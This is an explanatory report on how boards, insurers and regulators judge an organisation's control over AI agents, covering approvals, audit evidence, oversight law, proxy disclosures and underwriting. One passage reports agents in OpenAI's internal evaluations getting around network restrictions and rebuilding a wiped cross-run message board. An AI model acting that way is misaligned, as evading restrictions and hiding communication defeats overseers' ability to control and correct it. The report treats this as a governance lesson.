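# How boards, insurers and regulators assess an organisation's control over advanced AI

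## What does it mean for an organisation to control its AI systems?

An organisation controls its AI systems to the extent that the people responsible for them can decide what the systems may do, see what they are doing, and stop or correct them in time to make a difference. This question rarely came up with ordinary office software, because a program did roughly what its operator clicked. Control is harder with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task in several steps and can act through software tools. An agent can place an order, change code or refund a customer, whereas a simple chatbot produces text for someone to read. The deployer is the organisation that uses such a system, and the developer is the organisation that builds the underlying model. A company can be both, as when an AI laboratory uses its own models for its own work.

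Boards, insurers, regulators, auditors and investors all have reasons to judge how well an organisation controls its AI systems. These outside assessors don't run the systems themselves, so they depend on records, tests and other people's accounts.

A hypothetical distributor of kitchen equipment runs 200 AI agents. Some answer customers, some plan deliveries, and some adjust prices. One, the purchasing agent, buys stock. It may place orders of up to $5,000 by itself but must ask a human to approve anything larger.

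### Procedural control, and what people confuse it with

Procedural control is the practical ability of named people, following set procedures, to authorise, limit, monitor, stop and correct an AI system. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, define control similarly, as the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and intervene while they can still change the outcome. They distinguish technical control, which is whether anyone can in fact monitor, constrain or stop the system, from institutional control, which is whether somebody has the information, authority, independence and time to decide to do so. Procedural control needs both, since a stop button is no use at the weekend if nobody can reach the one person authorised to press it.

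An organisation can have a well-behaved model without having control over it. The hypothetical distributor's purchasing agent, for example, might go a year without placing a bad order even if no one at the company knew how to switch it off. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, distinguish good behaviour from control in a scheme for judging whether military AI is ready for use. The scheme has separate gates for alignment (whether the system pursues what its commanders intend), tested reliability and governance, which covers such things as a kill switch, version control and channels for operators to report problems. They do this because a model that is ready at deployment can stop being ready after retraining or as its performance drifts.

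Testing an AI agent before launch isn't enough to control it. Developers build agents to be flexible, so nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) concludes that people have to judge an agent's actions while it runs.

The separation has a limit, because a capable enough model can defeat a procedure. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal training and security evaluations got around network restrictions and communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. OpenAI wiped the agents' message board, but they built a new one within days of the evaluations restarting. A procedure that is adequate for a weak system may not control a strong one at all, so an assessor has to judge a procedure against the particular system it is meant to control.

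The number of policies an organisation has written is also a poor guide to its control over AI. In 2023 the UK Cabinet Office warned civil servants not to enter sensitive data into generative AI tools. *AI Deployment and Cyber Governance Failures in Public-Sector Organizations* (Salahuddin, Rooney and Hasan, 2026) reports that by then staff across Whitehall had been using the tools widely and sensitive data had already been disclosed. Rosenbacke and colleagues similarly call stop authority "a claim, not a fact" until someone has used or tested it.

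### The parts an assessor can check

Every check starts from a list of the systems in use. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology authority, recommends that a company issue every agent's identity from one central system, so that it can spot anomalies and remove identities it no longer needs. The control fails when an agent appears on no list, perhaps because a sales team set it up on a company card. The hypothetical distributor reports 200 agents, but an assessor who checks software subscriptions and login records may find 230.

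Each agent on the list needs a named owner. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends assigning accountability in advance to roles such as system owners and approvers, so that it doesn't depend on finding a single culprit after a failure. Salahuddin and colleagues describe government departments where IT, security, legal and procurement each have a mandate, but none covers the AI tools that front-line staff use, so no unit answers for an incident. A more ordinary failure is that an owner changes jobs and the register isn't updated.

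An agent's permissions determine how much damage an error can do. The usual principle is least privilege, under which an agent gets only the tools and data its task requires, but permissions tend to grow. Someone at the hypothetical distributor gives the purchasing agent write access to the supplier list to fix a one-off problem and nobody withdraws it, so the agent can now create a supplier as well as pay one. IMDA prefers limits in the software around an agent to limits in its written instructions, which the agent may not follow. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company among IMDA's case studies, does this with a payroll agent. The human resources director sets a ceiling for each month's bank transfer, and secure hardware blocks any action outside the authorisation.

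Some actions should wait for human approval. IMDA's guidance recommends this for irreversible, high-stakes or unusual actions. Dayos, a software company described in the guidance, lets its agent resolve the 60% of internal IT tickets that are low-risk and reversible. An engineer must sign off on another 30%, and the agent may not handle the last 10%, which includes security changes. Approval fails as a control when the approver says yes to everything, and this is hard for outsiders to detect.

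Monitoring needs records that tie each action to one agent. *AGL-1* (2026), a proposed design for company AI governance, requires these records to include at least the agent's identity, plan and tool calls, the status of any approval, the result, and any rollback. Even with these records, a company may not understand what its agents are doing. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic from the company's agents in May 2026 but didn't understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

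The power to stop means that a particular person can take the agent offline at any hour, without waiting for a supplier. This power can fail for technical reasons or because the business no longer works without the agent. IMDA warns that staff may lose the ability to do critical tasks by hand. If the hypothetical distributor's buyers have forgotten how to place orders themselves, staff will be reluctant to switch off the purchasing agent during a busy period.

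Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done, so an assessor should check recovery separately. If an agent has sent forty wrong orders to suppliers, for example, the company may be bound by forty contracts. The assessor should ask which actions the company can reverse, how, and when someone last tried.

An organisation can easily overlook the need to control changes that someone else makes. A developer may update the model beneath the hypothetical distributor's purchasing agent overnight, and the distributor's test results then no longer apply to the system it runs. IMDA treats model updates as a trigger for review. PwC Singapore, another of IMDA's case studies, makes the team that built its report-drafting agent, rather than the agent's users, responsible for watching for model changes.

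The last part of control is incident reporting. A buyer who cancels a wrong order without telling anyone leaves the cause in place. *The CASE Framework* (2026) proposes classifying every incident by the layer of control involved, which works only if staff report near misses as well as losses.

### Design and operating effectiveness

Financial auditors have terms for describing controls that exist on paper but fail in practice. *AS 2201*, the standard for examining controls over financial reporting from the US audit regulator, the PCAOB, distinguishes design effectiveness from operating effectiveness. A control is effective in design if it would work when carried out as written by competent people with the necessary authority. It is effective in operation if people actually carried it out over a period and it worked.

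The hypothetical distributor requires a human to approve purchases above $5,000. Whether this rule could work depends on its design. If the agent can split a $20,000 order into five orders of $4,000, the rule never applies. If the approver sees only the supplier's name and the total, they will miss a wrong quantity.

If the design is sound, an assessor can then check whether people follow the rule by sampling large orders and confirming that each approval came before the order went out. Establishing that the approver catches errors is harder, because careful and careless approvals leave the same entry in the log.

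People who approve an AI system's actions probably don't catch most of the dangerous ones. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone is weak evidence. Anthropic's test with dangerous commands is stronger evidence. According to Hyrax, a software blog, the human testers caught 143 of 1,053, or 13.6%, and their rate fell from roughly 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check caught 89%. The size of the gap between the testers and the check warrants some caution, because Anthropic was making the check the default in its own product.

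Reviewers did better in *EduPanel* (2026), where experts checked AI ratings of teaching videos. They still caught only 44% of planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of correct outputs. They revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right, so some seem to have noticed a problem without acting on it.

A clearer display may not fix this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched twelve people supervise a web-browsing agent. One of them believed the agent's log when it listed three items in a shopping cart, though the agent had added only two. The researchers later tested a redesigned display, also on twelve people. Participants found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. These are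 small studies of other kinds of work, and I wouldn't apply their percentages to a purchasing desk.

 They do suggest that a full file of approvals is weak evidence that anyone is checking.

PCAOB ranks the evidence an auditor can gather about a control. Asking staff is the weakest and never enough alone, observation and inspection of documents come next, and re-performing the control is the strongest. An assessor can also test approvals by planting errors. Suppose the hypothetical distributor adds 20 faulty orders to a month's requests (duplicates, an extra zero, a supplier that doesn't exist) and the approver rejects 12. The catch rate is 60%, though with only 20 trials the true rate could lie anywhere from about 36% to 81% at 95% confidence. IMDA suggests indicators that are easier to collect, such as how often and how quickly approvers overrule the agent, but a low override rate is as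 consistent with an inattentive approver as with a good agent. The approver doesn't have to catch every error, since PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective despite some deviations.

### Renting a model and building one

The hypothetical distributor rents the model behind its purchasing agent. It can set the agent's permissions, require approvals, keep its own logs and cut the connection to its ordering system. It can't retrain the model or inspect its internals, and may have little say over when the developer changes it. Salahuddin and colleagues describe this arrangement as consuming AI as a service instead of operating it as an asset. A developer that runs its own model can also retrain it, inspect its internals and decide when to change it, although the OpenAI episode shows that these powers don't guarantee control.

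A deployer remains responsible for its AI agents even when its control over them is limited. Practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) noted that deployers can struggle to oversee every agent and its decisions, while regulators argue that the deployer, not the model vendor, should be responsible. A deployer can use contracts to narrow this gap between responsibility and control. IMDA advises asking suppliers for disclosures about capabilities and data handling, separate identities for each agent, and logs of tool calls. If a supplier won't provide them, the deployer can choose another supplier or give the agent less to do.

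### What the board, the insurer and the regulator want to know

The same test result means different things to different assessors. Suppose the hypothetical distributor's approver catches 60% of faulty orders. The distributor's board wants to know whether management's account is true. Management may have accurately reported that a human approves every purchase above $5,000, but left out what the board most needed to know, which is that the approver misses 40% of faulty orders.

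An insurer wants to know what losses to expect. If the purchasing agent submits 50 faulty large orders a year and the approver misses 40% of them, 20 get through. At an average loss of $8,000 each, the expected annual loss is $160,000. The insurer will also ask about the worst case, such as whether one bad model update could corrupt hundreds of orders in a day.

A regulator wants to know whether the company meets its legal duties and whether other people are protected. It may care little that the hypothetical distributor bought too many ovens, but much more about customers whose data an agent exposed or suppliers the agent unfairly passed over. A company could therefore meet its legal duties without satisfying its insurer, or the reverse.

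The board can be counted as an outside assessor even though it governs the company. IMDA lists board members among the leaders who set goals for agents, define permitted uses and choose the overall approach to risk. But directors don't run the agents or watch the approver at work, and most of what they know about either comes from management. Their access to evidence is therefore similar to the insurer's, though they have more power to demand records and to replace the people who keep them. They are also judging arrangements they approved themselves, which gives them some reason to accept good news too easily.

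## What can a board find out about its own company's AI?

Directors learn about their company's AI from management's reports, their own committees, internal audit, outside advisers, and incidents that someone decides to report to them. Managers have some influence over all of these, so a board can receive plenty of accurate information and still miss the main problem.

### How information reaches directors, and how it goes missing

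Most of what directors read comes from management, which can leave out important information. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019), a Delaware Supreme Court decision, a shareholder alleged that managers at Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream maker, received five positive tests for listeria, a dangerous bacterium, in 2013 and ten more in 2014. The minutes of the 2014 board meetings record no discussion of these results. In April 2014, when further tests came back positive, the directors heard instead about a "good report" from a state environmental agency, which may well have been genuine but was about something else. Three people died in the outbreak that followed.

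A committee gives a few directors more time for a subject. Boeing's board created an Aerospace Safety Committee under a settlement with shareholders, after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people. *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026) describes a committee of independent directors with relevant expertise that met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. It received registers of safety risks, and management aimed to report significant safety events to it within 24 hours or as soon as practicable. Even so, in January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused doorway, blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet. Workers had removed four bolts to repair some rivets and hadn't put them back. They had kept no record of the removal, so the committee couldn't have read about the missing bolts.

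A board cannot see an AI agent that appears on no register. In a June survey by IBM (2026), 70% of technology executives said teams were deploying technology faster than IT could track, so management's list of agents may be incomplete.

Internal auditors are employees who test the company's controls, usually on behalf of the board's audit committee. They can pull records that a manager wouldn't have volunteered. But they examine only what is on their plan for the year, and a team that knows payroll well may know little about testing an AI agent. They can also find a real weakness that isn't the one that matters. For example, Boeing's internal auditors reported poor control of the tool inventory, but the shareholders who later sued didn't claim that this had contributed to the blowout.

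Outside advisers are more independent, provided the directors receive the advice itself rather than management's summary. In September 2014 a Blue Bell vice president told the board that a recent audit by the company's outside sanitation auditor "went well". According to the complaint, this was the only time food safety came up at board level before the recalls. Boeing's audit committee, by contrast, received reports from Deloitte, which identified workforce productivity as a challenge to management's own financial estimates. An adviser still covers only what the company hired them to examine. A consultant who reviews the hypothetical distributor's AI policy may not discover that its purchasing agent can split a large order into small ones.

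Management's reporting threshold determines which incidents reach the board. If the hypothetical distributor's managers tell directors only about AI errors that cost more than $50,000, the board won't hear about any of the twenty bad $8,000 orders that get past the approver each year. A fall in the number of reports is also hard to interpret. Boeing's staff made fewer reports through Speak Up, its channel for safety concerns, in 2023 than in 2022, perhaps because less was going wrong or because fewer people were willing to report problems.

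### What the law expects of directors

Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts have developed a duty of oversight from the 1996 case *Caremark*. Yim, Cohen and colleagues, in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, divide the duty into two parts. Directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company has systems for reporting and monitoring legal compliance and other key risks. They also must not, in bad faith, ignore clear warnings ("red flags") of illegal conduct or other wrongdoing that could seriously harm the company.

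Shareholders enforce the duty by suing directors on the company's behalf, and they usually lose early. *Duty of Oversight* (2026) notes that the judge who decided *Caremark* considered such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

The Blue Bell shareholder's case was allowed to proceed because the board appeared to have no reporting system for food safety. It had no food safety committee, no regular meeting time for the subject, and no rule that managers must bring it safety reports. Managers did report on operations in general, but according to a summary on JD Supra, a legal publishing site, the court wouldn't accept a system that let them choose whether to mention a "mission critical" risk. If a company's AI agents handle something central to its business and closely regulated, such as patient records at a hospital chain, a few remarks about AI in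 the chief executive's update probably wouldn't be enough either.

Shareholders find it much harder to show that directors ignored a warning. In August 2026 Zurn dismissed the suit over the door plug, although 95 pages of the complaint covered reports that Boeing's board and committees had received. Directors are liable only if they knew they were failing in their duty, so even gross negligence isn't enough. To count as a red flag, a warning must have reached the directors, pointed clearly to lawbreaking or serious harm, and resembled what later went wrong. Boeing's directors had learned that workers were still wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete, and that management's efforts hadn't yet brought meaningful improvement. Zurn treated this as a continuing risk that management was working on and that didn't require the board to step in.

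Zurn also distinguishes business risk, where directors have wide discretion, from legal compliance, where they may not knowingly let the company break the law. At the hypothetical distributor, an agent that orders too many ovens is a business risk. If an agent repeatedly sends customers' personal data to strangers, the company may be breaking the law, and directors who knew and did nothing would be at greater legal risk.

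Some suits do survive. Yim and colleagues contrast Boeing with a 2025 case about Regions Bank, in which the judge thought it reasonable to infer bad faith. The bank's board had put off ending an illegal practice for a year and a half, apparently to give the bank time to replace the revenue. Akin Gump's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026) describes another case, in which the court held that directors could be liable for failing to respond to clear signs of sexual misconduct.

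How judges would apply all this to AI is uncertain. In May 2026, Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis wrote in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* that no Delaware court had yet ruled on an oversight claim about AI. They also point out that people often can't tell why an AI system behaved as it did, which makes internal monitoring harder.

A board can meet this duty and still know little about its AI, because a court asks whether directors tried to stay informed. Wachtell Lipton (2026), a corporate law firm, calls a documented good-faith effort a "bulwark" against liability. Boeing's directors made such an effort, but their reporting system still missed the bolts. Directors who want to know whether the purchasing agent's approver catches mistakes have to ask for more than the law requires.

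### What companies disclose about their boards

Investors can't attend board meetings, so they rely on what companies publish, often in the proxy statements that US companies send shareholders before a vote. Counts of these disclosures vary widely. ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) uses January 2026 data on 3,048 US companies in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500 share indices. It found that only 245 (8%) disclosed that the board oversees AI, 275 (9%) had an AI policy, and 481 (16%) had at least one director with AI skills.

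ISS and its competitor Glass Lewis are proxy advisers, firms that advise shareholders on how to vote. Glass Lewis found much more disclosure among the biggest companies. *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (Wenger, March 2026) reports on the 2025 proxy statements of the S&P 100, a group of very large US companies. Of these companies, 54% disclosed oversight of AI by the full board or a committee, and 45% had an AI policy. Only 28% disclosed both.

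Company size could account for most of the gap between 8% and 54%. If both firms counted the same way, 54 of ISS's 245 companies would be in the S&P 100, and only about 6.5% of the other 2,948 companies in ISS's sample would disclose board oversight. AI policies are also rarer in samples that include smaller companies. *2026 Proxy Season Global Trends* (Castro, Çelikmen and colleagues, August 2026) puts the share with a policy at about 21% of the Russell 1000, roughly the thousand largest US listed companies. That is less than half Wenger's figure for the S&P 100 and more than twice ISS's figure for its wider sample.

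Glass Lewis and ISS also define an AI policy differently. Glass Lewis accepts a clear description of the ethical considerations that govern a company's use of AI, while ISS refers to established policies for developing, deploying and monitoring AI.

Large European companies disclose more. Castro and colleagues found that around seven in ten had board oversight of AI, a significant increase on the year before. More than half of large companies in continental Europe had an AI policy, up from about one in five in 2025. In the UK, over four in ten had one. The rise was so fast that some companies may just have started describing what they already did.

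*Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season*, by Henderson and Smith for the accounting firm EY, reports that the share of S&P 500 companies crediting at least one director with AI experience rose from 11% in 2022 to 37% in 2026. But only 5% of S&P 500 directors had such experience on their published record, so a board with any AI experience often relies on one person. Companies also have a reason to describe directors' AI experience generously, since investors are asking for it.

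Companies mention AI as a risk more often than they mention anyone overseeing it. The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026) reports that the share of S&P 500 companies disclosing AI as a risk rose from 12% in 2023 to 83% in 2025. A company can add a risk to its annual filing without changing how it runs its AI.

A disclosure of board oversight shows only that the company has made someone responsible for it. According to their proxy statements, Meta assigns oversight of AI to its privacy and product compliance committee, and Lockheed Martin divides it between the full board and three committees. Shareholders can't tell from this whether the directors see test results or have ever made management fix a problem. Boeing, for example, could have published a favourable description of its safety committee the week before a door plug blew off one of its planes.

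A company's silence about AI policy is also weak evidence that it has none. ISS suggests that most of these companies are adopting AI in a "policy vacuum", but some may have policies they haven't published.

### How investors use the disclosures

Investors use these disclosures mainly to decide which companies to question. ISS recommends that they focus on sectors where companies use a lot of AI but have little formal governance, and ask how deep the board's oversight goes. In Glass Lewis's 2024 survey, 65% of US investors said every company should clearly disclose its board's oversight of AI, but in the 2025 survey, 67% said they judge AI issues case by case.

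Investors can also compare a company's statements with other evidence. Henderson and Smith report that investors increasingly use AI tools to read filings, and that these tools can compare the filings with job advertisements and employee reviews. If the hypothetical distributor told shareholders that trained staff carefully review every large order, an employee's complaint about approving 300 orders a day would cast doubt on that claim.

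Directors rarely lose their seats over any of this. Chairs of audit, risk and technology committees at S&P 500 companies averaged 97% support in 2026. Across all the US companies Glass Lewis covers, 63 nominees failed to win a majority, for whatever reason, and only four of them have left their boards. Shareholders can also file their own proposals, and nine in the 2025 season explicitly addressed companies' use of AI. Several AI-related proposals at Meta won high support from shareholders unaffiliated with the company, but the vote totals didn't show this because Meta has two classes of shares with unequal voting power.

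Shareholders who suspect wrongdoing can ask for a company's internal records. Boeing's shareholders did this under Delaware law before they sued, and they based their complaint largely on the board's own documents.

### What happens after an incident reaches the top

Public disclosures rarely show how leaders respond when an AI system fails. IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* gives executives' own accounts. The polling firm Censuswide surveyed 3,221 executives for IBM between 14 and 24 September 2026, at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in eight European and Middle Eastern countries. Eighty percent said an AI-related incident had reached their board or top executives in the past year. Of those organisations, 40% changed their AI governance policy or framework in response.

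The 80% covers everything from a wrong decision to a security breach and includes incidents that went no further than the chief technology officer, so it doesn't show how often boards hear about failures. The other 60% may still have responded in some way. Market Business News points out that a company might retrain its staff or change its software without changing its policy.

IBM also asked what organisations do when they want to deploy AI before their governance is ready. Of the executives surveyed, 56% said they carry on within agreed risk limits while governance catches up, and 33% said they delay. Carrying on may be sensible if someone enforces the limits, but the survey doesn't show whether anyone does.

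In IBM's survey, 98% of organisations had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. This is far above ISS's 8%, partly because IBM asked executives at large organisations in other countries what they had arranged privately, while ISS counted what US companies had published. There was much less agreement about who answers for harm from an AI agent. Only 17% chose the chief information or technology officer, the most common answer. Only 37% had a formal estimate, reviewed by the board, of what gaps in their AI governance could cost. IBM sells AI technology and consulting, so it has a commercial interest in executives worrying about these gaps.

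### A one-page report for the hypothetical distributor

Directors can limit management's power to decide what the board is told by choosing the measures themselves and asking for the same ones every quarter. The hypothetical distributor's board might ask for the following page, in which every figure is invented.

| Measure | Latest figure (hypothetical) | How the board can check it |
|---|---|---|
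| Agents in use, on the register, and with a current owner | 230, 200 and 184 | Internal audit searches login records and card payments, then compares owners with the payroll |
| Agents that can spend money or change records without approval | 46, up from 38 | Internal audit reads the permission settings |
| Planted faulty orders that the approver caught | 12 of 20 | Internal audit plants them without warning the purchasing team |
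| Time needed to stop the purchasing agent | 3 hours 40 minutes, on a Saturday | A director picks the time and watches |
| Incidents and near misses, by who noticed first | 14: staff 9, customers or suppliers 5 | Internal audit compares the log with complaints and returned goods |
| Model changes since the last full test | 3, with tests repeated after 1 | In part: internal audit compares the developer's notices with test records |
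| Known problems still open after six months | 6 | In part: internal audit retests problems that managers have closed |
| Expected yearly loss from faulty large orders, and worst single day | $160,000 and $1.5 million | With difficulty: both depend on management's assumptions |

The board gets its best evidence from the planted orders and the stop drill, because it can arrange both without relying on management's account. Planting errors has a precedent at Boeing, where managers told the safety committee that they were expanding a programme of deliberately leaving debris on aircraft to see whether inspectors found it.

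These checks are only as independent as the people who carry them out. If the finance director decides what internal audit may test, or edits its findings before the board sees them, the board is again relying on management's account. The audit committee should choose the tests and receive the results directly. If the distributor is too small to have internal auditors, it can hire someone from outside for a few days a year.

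The expected loss is the figure directors should trust least. It assumes 50 faulty large orders a year at $8,000 each, and it uses a catch rate measured with only 20 planted orders. Uncertainty in that rate alone means the yearly loss could be from about $76,000 to $256,000. That range still depends on management's unverified figures of 50 orders and $8,000 each. The worst-day loss assumes 300 bad orders at the agent's $5,000 limit, and a director could reasonably ask why there couldn't be more than 300.

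A quarterly page is too slow for emergencies, so the board also needs a rule about what it must be told within a day. Boeing's 24-hour target is a reasonable model. For the distributor, the rule should cover the running total of losses as well as single large ones, or a series like the twenty $8,000 orders will be missed again.

Directors can also observe the work themselves. Boeing's safety committee arranged for some of its members to join a factory inspection that took place 13 days after the door plug blew off. Before anything goes wrong, a director of the hypothetical distributor could spend an hour beside the person who approves the purchasing agent's orders and see how long each approval takes.

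## How do insurers decide whether an AI deployment is insurable?

An insurer can cover a risk if it can estimate how often losses will happen and how large they will be, if it could survive a very bad year, and if customers will pay the premium this requires. Underwriting is the insurer's decision whether to accept a customer's risk, at what price and on what conditions. Underwriters usually know less about a company's AI than its directors do, but they can turn the company away if they dislike the company's answers to their questions, and the insurer loses money if they misjudge the risk.

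Suppose one of the distributor's customer-service agents tells a restaurant to connect a gas oven the wrong way, and the kitchen burns down. The distributor puts the chance of such a loss at 2% a year and the cost at $5 million.

### From application to decision

The distributor fills in an application, normally with a broker's help. The form asks about its business, its past losses and the cover it wants. The underwriter may then ask how the distributor uses and controls AI. Beazley, a British insurer, makes answering structured questions about AI governance a condition of cover, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

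Insurers that sell AI-specific policies sometimes test the system too. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that they often rely on simulations of how likely the AI is to make errors, which amount to "a de facto audit". An insurer might send the hypothetical distributor's customer-service agent 1,000 questions about installing ovens and count the dangerous answers. If it found two, it would still have to guess how many real customers ask such questions, how many follow the advice, and how often a fire results.

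Munich Re, a German reinsurer, avoids some of this guesswork with its aiSure policy. It agrees an accuracy or error rate with the customer and pays if the AI performs worse, so it can test the same thing it insures. This suits a system with one measurable task, such as the mortgage-screening tool that Munich Re evaluated and now covers. Such a policy would be harder to write for an agent that answers any question a user asks.

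The underwriter can then refuse, accept, or accept on terms that leave part of the risk with the customer. A limit caps what the insurer pays, so with a limit of $2 million the hypothetical distributor would bear $3 million of the $5 million fire loss. Under a retention, or deductible, the customer pays the first part of any loss. A condition might require an engineer to check every answer about gas. An exclusion removes a kind of loss from the cover.

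Insurance is a poor way to deal with the twenty faulty $8,000 orders that get past the distributor's purchasing approver each year. They happen so regularly that an insurer would have to charge the full $160,000 plus its own costs. With a retention of $50,000 per loss, the distributor would bear all twenty losses itself and so have a reason to improve its approvals.

### What a control is worth

A 2% annual chance of losing $5 million is an expected loss of $100,000 a year. If an engineer checks every answer about gas before the customer sees it, and this halves the chance of a fire, the expected loss falls to $50,000. The control is therefore worth $50,000 a year to whoever bears the loss.

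The premium has to cover more than the expected loss. Staff, the broker's commission and claims handling might cost the insurer $40,000 a year for this policy. The insurer must also be able to pay a $5 million claim in a year when the distributor has paid a small fraction of that in premium. Suppose it holds only $1 million of capital against the policy because it expects that most of its other customers won't claim at the same time. If its investors want a 6% return on that capital, the premium rises by another $60,000.

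| Hypothetical yearly figures | No engineer's check | Check proven to work | Check exists on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the $5 million loss | 2% | 1% | 1.6% |
| Expected loss | $100,000 | $50,000 | $80,000 |
| Insurer's expenses | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Return on capital | $60,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Premium | $200,000 | $150,000 | $180,000 |

The proven check halves the risk of a fire but cuts the premium by only a quarter. The insurer's expenses don't change, and because a fire would still cost $5 million, the insurer may need almost as much capital as before.

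In the last column, the underwriter has read the distributor's policy on gas questions but thinks there is only a 40% chance that anyone follows it. The average chance of a loss is then 1.6%, and the distributor saves $20,000 on its premium instead of $50,000. If the checks cost $35,000 a year, the saving covers them only if the distributor can prove that they work. Customers have much less reason to pay for controls that their insurer can't verify.

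The 2% is also a guess. An underwriter who thinks 1% and 5% are equally likely has to use the average, 3%, which gives an expected loss of $150,000. A careful company can therefore face a high price simply because the insurer knows little about its kind of risk.

Poor information causes two further problems, which CSIS treats as central to AI insurance. A company may become careless once it has cover (moral hazard), and the companies with the riskiest AI are the keenest to buy it (adverse selection). If the hypothetical insurer charges everyone $200,000, a distributor that knows its checks work may decide the policy is overpriced and leave. The remaining customers are then riskier on average, so the insurer has to raise its price again.

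### What underwriters ask

Insurers haven't settled on a standard set of questions about AI. CSIS finds no equivalent of the questionnaires that became a common security checklist for companies buying cyber insurance, which covers losses from incidents such as hacking and data theft. The main US regulatory guidance, a 2023 bulletin from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, addresses insurers' own use of AI but not their customers' use.

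Insurers have acknowledged that they know little about their customers' use of AI. In mid-2025 the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriters at Lloyd's of London, surveyed 144 market participants and reported that most answers reflected opinion rather than data. It found that underwriters collected little data on customers' AI use and that it was often unclear whether a customer used AI at all. *Artificial Insurance* (Kenneally, 2025) similarly described underwriters who relied on general cyber questionnaires and had too few colleagues with AI expertise. Practice has probably improved since, at least at insurers such as Beazley.

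The wording of AI insurance policies suggests some of what an underwriter needs to know. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* notes that some policies cover a model only if the customer listed it in advance, and only for the stated use. Others exclude any system whose workings the customer can't explain. Under the first kind of policy, the 30 agents missing from the hypothetical distributor's register might not be covered. The distributor would also need to ask whether a model still counts as the one it listed after the developer updates it.

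Cowbell, a cyber insurer, plans to sell a policy to small and medium-sized US businesses from January 2027. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* says the policy will cover failures such as agents exceeding their authority or acting without required approval. To claim for either of these, a company would presumably have to show what authority it had given the agent and which actions needed approval, which would be difficult without a written record.

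Kenneally recommends that insurers require documents about the model, checks on its outputs, human oversight of important decisions, and tests against deliberate attack. Few insurers have published enough about the questions they ask to show how many of these recommendations they have adopted.

#### Do the usual cyber questions help?

Many underwriters ask whether a company has standard cyber controls, such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. To test how relevant such controls are to AI, Kenneally analysed 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026. According to *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), she took incidents from sources such as the AI Incident Database, recorded the type and severity of each, and then judged whether a standard control, already in place, would plausibly have prevented or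 materially reduced the harm.

In 329 of the 357 cases (92%), she found no standard cyber control that applied. In the other 28, she judged that existing controls would have helped but not fully prevented the incident.

Authentication verifies who is logging in and software updates fix known weaknesses, but neither can show whether an authorised agent has made a sensible decision. The hypothetical distributor's customer-service agent could give dangerous advice about gas even if its network were perfectly secure.

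The 92% figure is weaker than the reasoning behind it. Public databases contain incidents that someone noticed and reported, which may differ from the losses companies claim for. They also omit most attacks that cyber controls stopped, because blocked attacks rarely make the news, so the controls look less useful than they are. The coding depends on one person's judgement of what would have happened, and another coder might have counted more cases of partial help. Kenneally also has a commercial interest in the result, because she is chief executive and co-founder of DLTASKOP, which aims to give underwriters evidence for pricing AI risk.

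Even if the true figure is well below 92%, an underwriter who asks only about passwords and software updates will miss many ways an agent can cause a loss. But companies might still have been able to prevent the incidents in the study. The engineer who checks answers about gas is a useful control, for example, but a cyber questionnaire wouldn't cover it.

### When an application is wrong

An underwriter often accepts a company's description of its controls and finds out only after a loss whether it was true. This can lead to a dispute, as it did in 2022 between the insurer Travelers and International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer in Illinois.

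When ICS applied to Travelers for a cyber policy, it had to submit a separate form about its use of multi-factor authentication, according to JD Supra. ICS's president signed both the form and the application in March 2022. The company also told Travelers that hackers had used an administrator's username and password in a ransomware attack in December 2020, and that it had since improved its security. The policy began on 4 April and, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2022), was worth $1 million.

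In May, ransomware hit ICS again. After investigating, Travelers alleged that the company "only used MFA to protect its firewall" (Insurance Journal, 2022). The server did not have MFA. Travelers refused to pay and on 6 July asked a federal court in Illinois to rescind the policy, or treat it as though it had never existed. It argued that the false statements had materially affected its decision to accept the risk.

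The court never decided whether Travelers was right. On 26 August the two sides jointly asked the court to rescind the policy, which their filing called "null and void, from its inception", according to Insurance Journal. ICS agreed that it had no cover for any past, present or future claim. The parties dismissed the case with prejudice, so Travelers couldn't bring it again, and each side paid its own costs. *Travelers v. ICS underscores need to respond carefully*, from the insurance broker Lockton, notes that the judgment for Travelers followed ICS's agreement to rescission.

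The case is therefore weak as a legal precedent, and the claim about the firewall remains an allegation. It is still a useful warning, because ICS lost the whole policy over one control. Travelers' complaint listed "incorrect statements" as well as concealment, so it didn't depend only on showing that ICS meant to deceive.
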